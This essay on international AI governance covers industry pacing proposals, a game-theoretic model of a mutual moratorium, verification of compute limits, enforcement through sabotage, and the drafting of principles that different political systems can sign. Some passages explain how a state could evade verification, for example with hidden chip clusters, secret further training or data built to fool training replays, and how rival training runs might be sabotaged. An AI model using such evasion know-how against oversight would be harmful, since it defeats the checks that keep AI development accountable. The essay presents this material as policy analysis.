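Some critics wanted the companies to act themselves. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws urged the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, made a similar point when he signed. The usual defence for not acting is that a company needs a neutral body to confirm that its rivals are slowing down too (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Companies that jointly hold back products may also break competition law. But a company can keep proper records or admit outside evaluators now despite both obstacles.

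Others suspect that leading companies want a slowdown to protect themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slower pace. He agrees that competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Some limits would also preserve the leader's advantage. If every company could use 15% of its chips for research on stronger models, a company with a million chips could use 150,000, while one with 100,000 could use only 15,000.

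Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", and China's Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. In response to the fear of losing to China, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to copy or steal from. That is plausible, but Chinese companies could still make their own discoveries. The American public may be more receptive than Trump. In an October poll cited in josefely (2026), *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

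The petition was also vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that it played down the chance of human extinction. Leicht (2026) says in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how to enforce it.

### Proposals for setting the pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) later proposed three more specific steps: giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. The White House accord of 29 September adopted part of the first step. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators but leaves companies to police themselves.

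In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still rejected a pause. He suggested a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures would gain. The figures for delays to models come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and the figure for a cap comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

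| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One large training run starts six weeks late while other research continues | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 weeks before AI can fully automate AI research |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months before the same point |
| Cap of 15% on the share of compute for research that makes models more capable | About a year before an intelligence explosion |

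The estimates suggest that a measure has little effect if researchers can carry on with everything it doesn't restrict, but they are rough, and the group that made them wants a much longer slowdown. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. Amodei puts more hope in careful engineering and domestic rules.

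### When a moratorium serves both sides

Roussel and colleagues calculate when two purely self-interested states would both stop racing to superintelligence. In their model, each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. Four variables determine the choice:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far ahead the leader is.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** 0 if a safe loss is as good as a safe win, and 1 if the winner takes everything.
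- **Cost of losing control (C):** the harm from a catastrophe, where 1 equals the value of a safe win.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, which makes the winner harder to predict.

If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), σ is 0.1 and the rivals are level (q = 0.5), the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6. If the rival races, a similar formula gives about 8.9, because a state that pauses alone will probably lose. The table compares level rivals with a leader that is 0.2 ahead and so has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

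| Position | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level rivals | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause, depending on trust | C above 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance | C below 1.4 | C from 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the follower races | C above 3.6 |

A state that fears catastrophe enough will therefore pause out of self-interest, but a state in the lead may pause while its rival keeps racing. A smaller prize makes a joint pause easier. When the rivals are evenly matched, cutting the prize W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8, and doubling σ has about the same effect.

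Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards a pause because they increasingly fear losing control. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes that governments created in 2023 and 2024, none of which measure C. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that he puts W close to 1, which makes a pause harder.

The model's pause is also milder than the word moratorium suggests, because when both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, safely. A ban that left nobody with superintelligence would remove that reward. The model leaves out the problem that verification has to solve, which is that a state could claim to pause while racing in secret.

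### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks, which are to confirm that a country's declared work is what it claims and that it has no large undeclared work. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so smaller users could keep their privacy. Its six layers of verification are features built into chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence.

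| Check | What it can show | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power a country could have | Manufacturers have sales records, but no international register exists, and smuggled chips escape the count |
| Observing power use | Whether a site is busier than its owner says | Satellites can help find large sites; meters that both sides trust need development |
| Inspecting data centres | Which chips are present and how they connect | Arms inspectors have done similar work, but no AI agreement allows it |
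| Checking declared training runs | Whether a model came from the stated code, data and computing power | Companies can keep logs; secure checks between rivals need development |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects and false records | Could start soon, but depend on staff being willing and safe to talk |
| Intelligence | Secret sites and purchases | Already in use, but governments are reluctant to show their evidence |

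Declared training runs offer the best chance of proving compliance without revealing secrets. A developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training. An inspector picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the results match. If a developer has faked 5% of the intervals, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one fake. The inspectors could do this on a small, sealed group of computers that both countries have examined and that reports only whether the results match. American inspectors at the Votkinsk gate similarly checked compliance without seeing the whole factory.

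This method is not ready. Developers might design code or data to fool a partial repeat, and Baker and colleagues say testing for such tricks is still an unsolved problem. They expect people could evade the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research improves them. A country might also suspect that its rival had tampered with the chips or monitoring devices. The layers that rely on people need no new technology, but a small, loyal team may keep a secret for years, as Biopreparat's much larger staff did.

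Newer work focuses on checking companies within one country. Anthropic has begun admitting outside evaluators, which Amodei compares to bank supervisors working alongside a bank's employees. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify it by purpose and publish totals that an independent auditor has checked. In their illustration, a company spends 64% of its computing power on research that makes models more capable and 19% on serving customers. A cap would shift most of the computing power used for that research to other uses.

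Auditors would have to make hard judgements, because safety research often makes a model more capable too. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust an auditor that American companies had hired. Still, companies can find the faults in the logs and methods now, and both could later be used in an international agreement.

Verification only shows whether a country is obeying a rule. Baker and colleagues stress that someone must separately establish whether the rule makes AI safer. For example, inspectors might confirm that every training run stayed below a limit that was too high to make AI safer.

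### How many chips a secret project needs

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10^27 operations, about ten times the size of the runs that developers probably passed in 2025. A typical AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might keep it usefully busy 40% of the time. A run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, then requires

10^27 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 290,000 chips

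The site would be hard to hide. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, it would draw about 400 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. A group of 10,000 chips might be easier to hide because it would draw only 14 megawatts, but it would need about eight years to finish the same run.

The check weakens as developers learn to reach the same performance with less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model's performance two years later would take an eighth as much computing power. A cheat could also start with a model that the agreement allowed and train it further in secret.

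| Situation | Secret operations needed | Time on 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10^27 | 8 years |
| Two years of better algorithms | 1.25 × 10^26 | 1 year |
| The same, with chips twice as fast | 1.25 × 10^26 | 6 months |
| Extra training on a permitted model, needing a tenth of the full run | 10^26 | 9–10 months |

A shorter project also gives the rival less time to discover it. If intelligence agencies had a 20% chance each year of finding the hidden site, they would have an 83% chance of finding it over eight years.

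Governments could respond by lowering the limit as algorithms improve. They would need a body that could measure the improvement, and each reduction would bring more ordinary companies under inspection. They could also limit the total computing power used for research, as Larsen and Dean suggest, so that a developer could not avoid the rule by splitting one large run into many small ones. Neither change would reveal hidden chips, so an agreement would be easiest to check if governments started counting chips before many had disappeared from the records.

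### What happens to a country that cheats

Detecting a violation achieves little if nobody responds to it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government tends to overlook violations to keep negotiations going. The history of the intermediate-range missile treaty partly supports this. In 2014, after the treaty's inspections had ended, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. It withdrew from the treaty only in 2019, and Russia kept the missile.

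In AI, five years would be far too long. The parties could agree on penalties in advance, starting with small ones they would be willing to use. For example, a country that blocked an inspection could lose its supply of imported chips until it allowed the inspection, while its rivals could exceed their own limits by the same amount. Cutting off chips would work less well against a country that made its own. Baker and colleagues also warn against giving one party sole control of a monitoring system that can switch off chips, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

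Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of enforcement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then attack the data centre's power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself. The threat of sabotage would deter states from trying. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and treats it as already largely in place. The proposal is attractive mainly because it requires neither trust nor a treaty.

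Critics doubt that the threat would work as reliably as nuclear deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that it could make the rivalry less stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state would have to act against an AI project before it succeeded, with uncertain evidence of what it could do. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted clearer and earlier limits, because states cannot keep within limits that nobody has defined. A government might also refuse to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centre, even after proving that the rival had cheated.

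Sabotage often only delays a rival's program. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them and later installed many more. A state can also attack to stop weapons programs that no longer exist, as happened in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The threat of sabotage gives an innocent country a reason to accept inspection, since inspection can prove that the country is not worth attacking. But inspectors who learn where every large data centre is, and how it gets its power, also gain a list of targets. A country that expects its rival to use that list will spread out and hide its chips, which makes any limit harder to check.

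## Writing principles that different political systems can sign

The parties have to agree on the wording of a limit before inspectors can check whether a government is keeping to it. This is difficult when the parties include one-party states, democracies and monarchies, which disagree about who may govern and how much an individual owes the state. Drafters can avoid much of that dispute by asking every government to agree to the same conduct and letting each justify it in its own way.

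### Agreeing on conduct without agreeing on reasons

In the 1940s, advocates of opposed ideologies agreed on a list of human rights. According to the French philosopher Jacques Maritain, they said they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

The American philosopher John Rawls described one kind of agreement like this, which he called an overlapping consensus. People with different religions or philosophies support the same principles, each for moral reasons within their own outlook. For example, a Catholic may support religious toleration because faith must be free, and an atheist because nobody should impose a belief on others. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only until it is strong enough to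 win. An overlapping consensus can survive a shift in power because the stronger side still thinks the principles are right. Rawls was describing citizens of a democracy, so applying the idea to rival governments stretches it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) asks for less in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, which describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result and on narrow reasons for it without settling the fundamental principle. Two judges may agree on a prison sentence even though one wants to deter crime and the other to punish it. Sunstein observes that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Diplomats often do the opposite, replacing a disputed detail with a broader phrase.

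Suppose an American officer wants a person to approve every nuclear launch because an elected president must answer for it, and a Chinese officer wants the same because the Communist Party must command the army. Their agreement is incompletely theorized. It becomes an overlapping consensus only if each side thinks human approval is morally right and would keep requiring it even when an automatic system offered a military advantage.

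### Applying the ideas to AI

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to two groups of AI policy researchers, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and the other with more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas argue that such agreements suit problems that need urgent action while the underlying dispute shows no sign of ending. For instance, both groups could support more caution in publishing research that criminals might misuse, one because it fears fraud today and the other because it fears what later systems could do.

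To show why unity matters, Stix and Maas point to scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Stix and Maas also note that an agreement can be brittle if nobody has explored when each party would stop supporting it. The treaty's later history illustrates this weakness. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it had come to worry more about missiles from smaller countries than about a race with Moscow.

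Their other main warning is against vague drafting. A certification scheme with named safety tests gives people something to do, while "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" does not. Agreeing on a sentence that vague can be worse than having no agreement, because it hides the disagreement and changes nothing.

When states rather than researchers use this method, cheating becomes a problem, and agreeing to disagree about reasons does nothing to prevent it. Without inspectors, the method therefore works best for conduct such as answering a hotline, where a government gains little by cheating.

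### Misunderstandings mistaken for conflicts of value

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) consider Europe and North America's cooperation with East Asia. They argue that mistrust between these regions comes more from misunderstandings, and less from fundamental disagreements, than people suppose.

China's social credit system is their clearest example. Western commentators often described it as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Researchers who studied it found a collection of separate schemes, some of them aimed at fraud and local corruption, and financial institutions issued most of the scores. Chinese accounts of Western privacy can also mislead, because they tend to describe only the United States and overlook the stricter European rules. Language makes the problem worse for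 English speakers, since few Western researchers read Chinese, while Chinese researchers usually read English.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also question the belief that China cares little about privacy. In November 2019, Chinese authorities banned 100 apps for violating users' privacy, and the Beijing AI Principles of the same year call for respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights". This evidence corrects that belief, but the bans protected people from companies and so don't answer the strongest Western criticism, which concerns surveillance by the state. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements remain about the individual, society and the state.

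Drafters can separate the two kinds of dispute by asking each side to decide the same concrete cases, such as whether a hospital may sell patients' records without their consent and whether the police may use face recognition to follow a peaceful protester. If two governments both answer no to the first question but differ on the second, they can write a clause about companies and stop arguing about whether their cultures value privacy.

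Critics fear that principles acceptable to every culture will be too thin to mean anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is stronger when several traditions support it independently. They cite the philosopher Charles Taylor's argument that Buddhist and Western thought can both ground human rights. They agree with the critics where parties sign for reasons with little moral content, or where one culture uses practical arguments to force its values on others. Whether a particular norm is thin depends mostly on how specifically its drafters describe the required conduct.

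### The drafting choices in order

The drafters should first decide how little the text needs to contain. If each clause is acceptable to 90% of governments, and their objections to different clauses are unrelated, then 73% (0.9³) would accept a text of three clauses, but only 35% (0.9¹⁰) would accept one of ten. In practice the same governments tend to object to several clauses, so fewer would be lost, but every added clause still gives some government a reason not to sign. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggest choosing the core clauses by where countries most need agreement, which is when one country's conduct endangers others, as with automated weapons that could escalate a crisis, or when a system built in one region is used in another. Countries can keep their own rules on matters such as the trade-offs in healthcare, which cultures weigh differently.

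Drafters also have to decide how general the principles should be. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that both abstract and particular agreements are useful. Agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech helps people write a constitution, and agreement on particular practices lets them live under it. International drafters can combine the two by stating the broad aim in the preamble and the required conduct in the clauses. They should spend most of their time on the clauses, because only the clauses contain obligations that a country can break.

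The third choice is what each country may interpret for itself. The Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024 obliges every party to address risks from private companies, but lets it choose between applying the treaty's duties to those companies directly and taking other measures. A text can generally leave open which institution acts, while fixing what that institution has to achieve. Each party should also publish its interpretation when it signs, so that the parties discover their differences before an incident. Negotiators need to agree on all the language versions together, to avoid confusions like the one over *anquan*.

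Some duties should allow no exceptions. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend certain rights in an emergency but never the bans on torture and slavery. An AI agreement might treat human approval of nuclear launches the same way. The list of such duties has to be very short, because a government that foresees any need for an exception will refuse to sign or break the rule when the need comes.

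The last choice is how the parties will review the text. AI changes so quickly that a precise clause can be out of date within a year or two. A fixed review date makes governments more willing to accept precise wording, because they know they can correct it. Each party should report what it has done, so that the review is based on evidence. If everything can be reopened at each review, a government may try to weaken the duties that allow no exceptions. The drafters can prevent this by requiring a larger majority to change those duties.

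### One clause in three versions

These choices are easier to judge in an actual clause. All three of the following invented versions concern human oversight.

Vague: "AI systems shall remain under appropriate human control."

A workable principle would read: "No AI system may take an action likely to kill people, or to cut off the public's power, water or hospital care, unless a named person has approved the action or set written limits that cover it. That person must have the information and authority to refuse. Each party decides who holds this role and reports every year how often a system exceeded its limits."

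An over-specified version would read, "An official independent of the government and the armed forces shall review each such action for at least ten minutes, with full access to the model's weights. An elected parliament shall publish the record within 30 days."

| Version | Who could sign | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Almost every government, including those of the United States and China | Very little, because each government decides what "appropriate" means |
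| Workable | Possibly both powers and most other countries, though armed forces may resist the reports | Each system would need a responsible person, written limits and a record of failures |
| Over-specified | At most a few parliamentary democracies, and only for civilian systems | A lot where it applied, but the main military powers would stay out |

The pledge AsiaOne reported, to involve people in military decisions that use AI, is close to the vague version. The over-specified version would exclude China, which has no officials independent of the Party, and the United States, whose ships may have only seconds to stop a missile. Many small countries would not have the staff to comply. The over-specified version has these problems because it prescribes institutions and times, which matter less than whether someone can refuse.

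The workable version names no political system and lets a commander set limits in advance for fast defence. A commander could still write limits so wide that they permit almost anything. The parties could reduce this risk by requiring every limit to state a place, a period and a type of target. A government could also leave embarrassing failures out of its report. To protect military secrets, the parties could report weapons failures privately to each other and publish only civilian failures.

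### What governments have signed

Most real texts are closer to the vague version. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first major set of such principles in May 2019. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them and kept the reference to "democratic values". China calls its own system a democracy, so it could accept the phrase without changing anything.

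| Text | Who accepted it | Characteristic wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019) | 42 countries at first | "human rights and democratic values" | Any forbidden use |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | 193 states, including China; the United States was not then a member | No AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance" | Any penalty |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Military use and firm duties |
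| Paris statement (2025) | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | "inclusive and sustainable" AI | Catastrophic risk |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | Wide access and voluntary cooperation | Binding limits |
| APEC statement (2026) | 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States, China and Russia | Members should consider policies that address risk and support responsible use | Limits on capability or military use |
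| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | 58 states, including the United States but not China | A "responsible human chain of command" | A ban on any weapon |

The UNESCO recommendation has the strongest prohibition in the table, and China accepted it. But the recommendation is not binding, and UNESCO can only ask members to report on their progress.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, but for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. A shorter text might have satisfied the United States, but it would not have resolved Britain's objections. A year later, both countries accepted the New Delhi declaration, which stressed the spread of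 AI and kept cooperation voluntary.

The military declarations suggest that governments become less willing to sign as texts become more practical. In 2023, the United States and China both supported a general call to action at a summit on military AI in The Hague. The next year in Seoul, China declined to endorse a more detailed blueprint. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of practical steps, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Relations between allies had also worsened by then, so the more specific wording may explain only part of the decline in support.

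### How consensus weakened the APEC texts

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a useful test because its 21 members include the United States, China and Russia, and any member can block a text. If each member independently had a 90% chance of accepting a clause, all 21 would accept it only 11% of the time. Negotiators therefore soften a clause until nobody objects.

American and Chinese officials could both find their own priorities in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), which a forum in Chengdu issued in July. The statement refers to members' "diverse needs" and encourages them to share experience. The Chinese version, published by APEC (2026), welcomes market-oriented policies, encourages members to "consider" policies that address risk, and encourages support for open-source models with strong safeguards. APEC lists secure development,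 responsible adoption, innovation and broad participation as the four areas of cooperation.

The members' disagreements became clear in November. Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the senior officials' meetings, announced an important consensus on AI but gave no details (Stan, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*, 2026). Two days later, President Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Xi again called for human control of AI (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). The leaders still adopted a joint document that day, the Shenzhen Outlook (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026).

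Omissions from a consensus text can be better evidence of who holds power than its wording. APEC's 2024 summit declaration mentioned multilateralism and the World Trade Organization, but its 2025 declaration mentioned neither. Analysts quoted by GDN Online attributed the change to American views.

Britain's next attempt will face the same difficulty because the G20 also works by consensus. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Countries will find beneficial use easiest to agree on and independent checks hardest, because checks would let outsiders see inside companies and perhaps armed forces. Britain could keep the difficult parts by putting them in a separate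 annex for willing countries, but the countries whose companies matter most might stay out.

### Two defences of sovereignty

The Trump administration objects to global rules on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". On this view, international officials would slow a technology that is bringing great benefits, and they would not answer to voters. The administration's view is also that authoritarian governments could use a seat on such a body to hold back American companies or make censorship look legitimate. Trump accepts that AI has "some bad elements", as quoted by IANS, but wants each country to deal with them itself.

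China's government puts equal weight on sovereignty but prefers to work through the United Nations, because every state has a seat there and no alliance controls admission. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. China also sponsors UN resolutions on helping poorer countries build AI skills. At the 2025 APEC summit, Xi proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which GDN Online reported as part of China's effort to take over a role Washington once played.

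The American objection is persuasive against a world regulator with power over companies, but weak against a clause that every government enforces at home. The Chinese position gives small countries a voice, but it also protects governments from criticism of how they treat their own people, and a new organisation with headquarters in Shanghai could give China unusual influence. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the members of a scientific panel on AI. The United States voted against it even though the panel is only advisory, which suggests that for now it may object to working through the UN as much as to the powers an international body would have.

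Both governments want to keep control of their domestic rules, so they could accept a text that leaves enforcement to each state and creates no new organisation. The workable clause on human oversight meets both conditions. Washington might still reject the clause's annual report as a first step towards global governance. If so, the parties could exchange reports directly instead of sending them to an international body.

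### Whether principles change behaviour

Governments and companies have already published many principles for AI. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents and found eleven broad themes. Transparency appeared in 73, fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No theme appeared in all 84. The documents also differed on what each theme meant, why it mattered and who should act on it. Shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that governments and companies agree on conduct.

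McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a code of ethics changes the decisions of people who write software. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short ethical scenarios, and told some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing. Those who saw the code chose no differently from the others. This is good evidence that handing someone a code does little by itself. But they read it only once and briefly, the decisions were imaginary, and no manager, colleague or penalty backed the code up, so the experiment does not show that an enforced code would fail too.

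The promises that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies at first, and later 20, promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to set risk thresholds. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria from industries where failures can kill people, and scored them between 8% and 35%.

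A dated, checkable promise led most of the signatories to produce a document, which is more than most declarations achieve, but the documents were weak. The audit also graded what companies wrote, not whether they followed it. A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how judging compliance can depend on a commitment's wording. Google made the model available in March 2025 as an "experimental" version and published safety information only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. A clause defining release as the first use by anyone outside the company would have settled the argument.

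Principles have more effect when critics can hold the signatories to them. In 1975 the Soviet Union and 34 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet leadership wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and in return it made promises on human rights that it did not intend to keep. The next year the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents formed a group in Moscow to record violations. The authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and forced the group to disband in 1982, but the act provided for follow-up meetings, where Western governments raised such cases for years. Critics could cite a standard that the Soviet leadership had accepted, although historians disagree about how much this contributed to the reforms of the late 1980s.

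Employees can do something similar in AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues describe how more than 4,000 Google workers protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, and how Google then let the contract lapse. Google also published principles that ruled out work on weapons. Pressure from staff changed the company's conduct for several years, but Google removed the weapons promise from its principles in February 2025.

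A voluntary text can last longer if legislators turn it into law. California and the European Union now require large developers to publish or maintain safety frameworks of the kind that companies promised in Seoul. The EU's AI Act also defines an AI system in terms close to the OECD's. Legislators might have passed these laws without the earlier texts, but the texts gave them wording that companies and governments had already accepted.

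### Whether tolerance of differences excuses abuse

A government that persecutes a minority with face recognition could sign a text that respects "diverse approaches", then tell its critics that the world has accepted its methods. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues themselves list China's tracking of Uighur Muslims among the uses of AI that feed mistrust, along with American uses in immigration control and criminal sentencing. An agreement that doesn't address such practices may be worse for the victims than no agreement.

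Countries worked with the Soviet Union to eradicate smallpox without approving of its labour camps, and they can sign an agreement on AI accidents with governments whose practices they condemn. Leaving China out would not free anyone from surveillance, and it would remove one of the two countries most able to cause or prevent a catastrophe. Excluding the United States over practices that other governments condemn would likewise leave those practices in place and remove the other.

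That defence holds only if the text covers no more than the shared danger. A clause on runaway AI agents can leave out policing, but when a broad declaration on "responsible AI" leaves it out, the omission looks like approval. Drafters can also add a sentence stating that nothing in the agreement reduces any duty under human rights law or limits criticism. If a government insists on removing that sentence, the others learn that it wants the agreement partly to protect itself from those duties or from criticism. They then have to decide whether the safety gain justifies giving it that protection, which it rarely will if the text is vague.

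### Whose assumptions count as universal

Some critics worry, conversely, that "universal" principles impose one group's values on everyone else. Among the 84 guidelines they reviewed, Jobin and colleagues found none from African or South American countries, apart from those of international organisations. Solidarity and sustainability, which might matter more to poorer countries, were also rare, appearing in six and 14 documents respectively. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues held a workshop with participants from Britain, China and Japan, and acknowledge that other regions matter too.

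Apparently neutral requirements can depend on conditions that wealthy countries take for granted. A rule that users must consent to the use of their data protects them only if they can read the notice and have another service to choose. A right to appeal against an automated decision helps little where courts take ten years to rule. Testing every model before use requires a laboratory and trained staff, and a country without them must buy the tests from abroad or give up the model.

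Human rights agreements offer a starting point that most governments have already accepted. Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020), in *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI*, consider using them as the basis for global standards while letting societies prioritize the rights differently. This answers part of the criticism, though a government can abuse this freedom by always putting security first.

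Governments sometimes dismiss a principle as Western when their own citizens are demanding it, as Soviet dissidents did when they cited the Helsinki Final Act. Before accepting that a norm is alien to a country, negotiators should ask its journalists, lawyers and minorities as well as its diplomats. They can also involve poorer countries before anyone writes a first draft. UNESCO did this to some extent for its 2021 recommendation, through public consultations and an expert group with members from every region. A country that joins when the text is nearly finished can usually only ask for exceptions, and may have little reason to put the rest into practice.

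## Making different national rules work together

Two governments can sign the same principle on AI safety and still write laws that differ on which models they cover, which tests a developer must run and which office receives the results. A developer that sells in both countries then has to do much of the same work twice. The governments can reduce this duplication while keeping their own laws if each uses evidence produced under the other's rules.

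### Four ways to connect rules

Countries can adopt identical rules, as the European Union's 27 member states do when a regulation applies word for word in all of them. They can instead share a technical standard, which is an agreed method of building, measuring or managing something. For example, two countries might measure car emissions the same way but set different limits.

Mutual recognition has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, the importing country accepts a foreign laboratory's tests of whether a product meets the importing country's rules. In the stronger form, it accepts a foreign regulator's approval under the foreign rules.

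A crosswalk is a table that lists each requirement in one rulebook beside its nearest equivalent in another.

| Arrangement | What a country has to trust | Main cost | National difference it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | That other countries enforce the text as strictly | Long negotiations, repeated for every change | Almost none |
| Shared standards | The experts who write the standard and the laboratories that use it | Committee work, equipment and training | Different limits and penalties |
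| Recognition of tests | The foreign laboratory | Inspecting laboratories and repeating some tests | Different rules |
| Recognition of approvals | The foreign regulator's skill and independence | Regular inspection, and the loss of a second full check | Different rules that give similar safety |
| Crosswalk | Only the accuracy of the table | Some staff time and regular updates | Any, because the table has no legal force |

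Standards and crosswalks work well together. Ten countries would need 45 crosswalks to connect every pair of rulebooks, but only ten if each country mapped its rules to one shared standard.

### How aviation regulators rely on one another

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet an international minimum. The regulator in the country where an aircraft is designed examines the design most closely and issues a type certificate. Other regulators then validate that certificate, usually concentrating on new features and areas where their own rules differ. Since 2011, an agreement has let American and European regulators rely on much of each other's work.

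The system had an excellent record. Airliners averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up this review after two crashes of the same new aircraft model.

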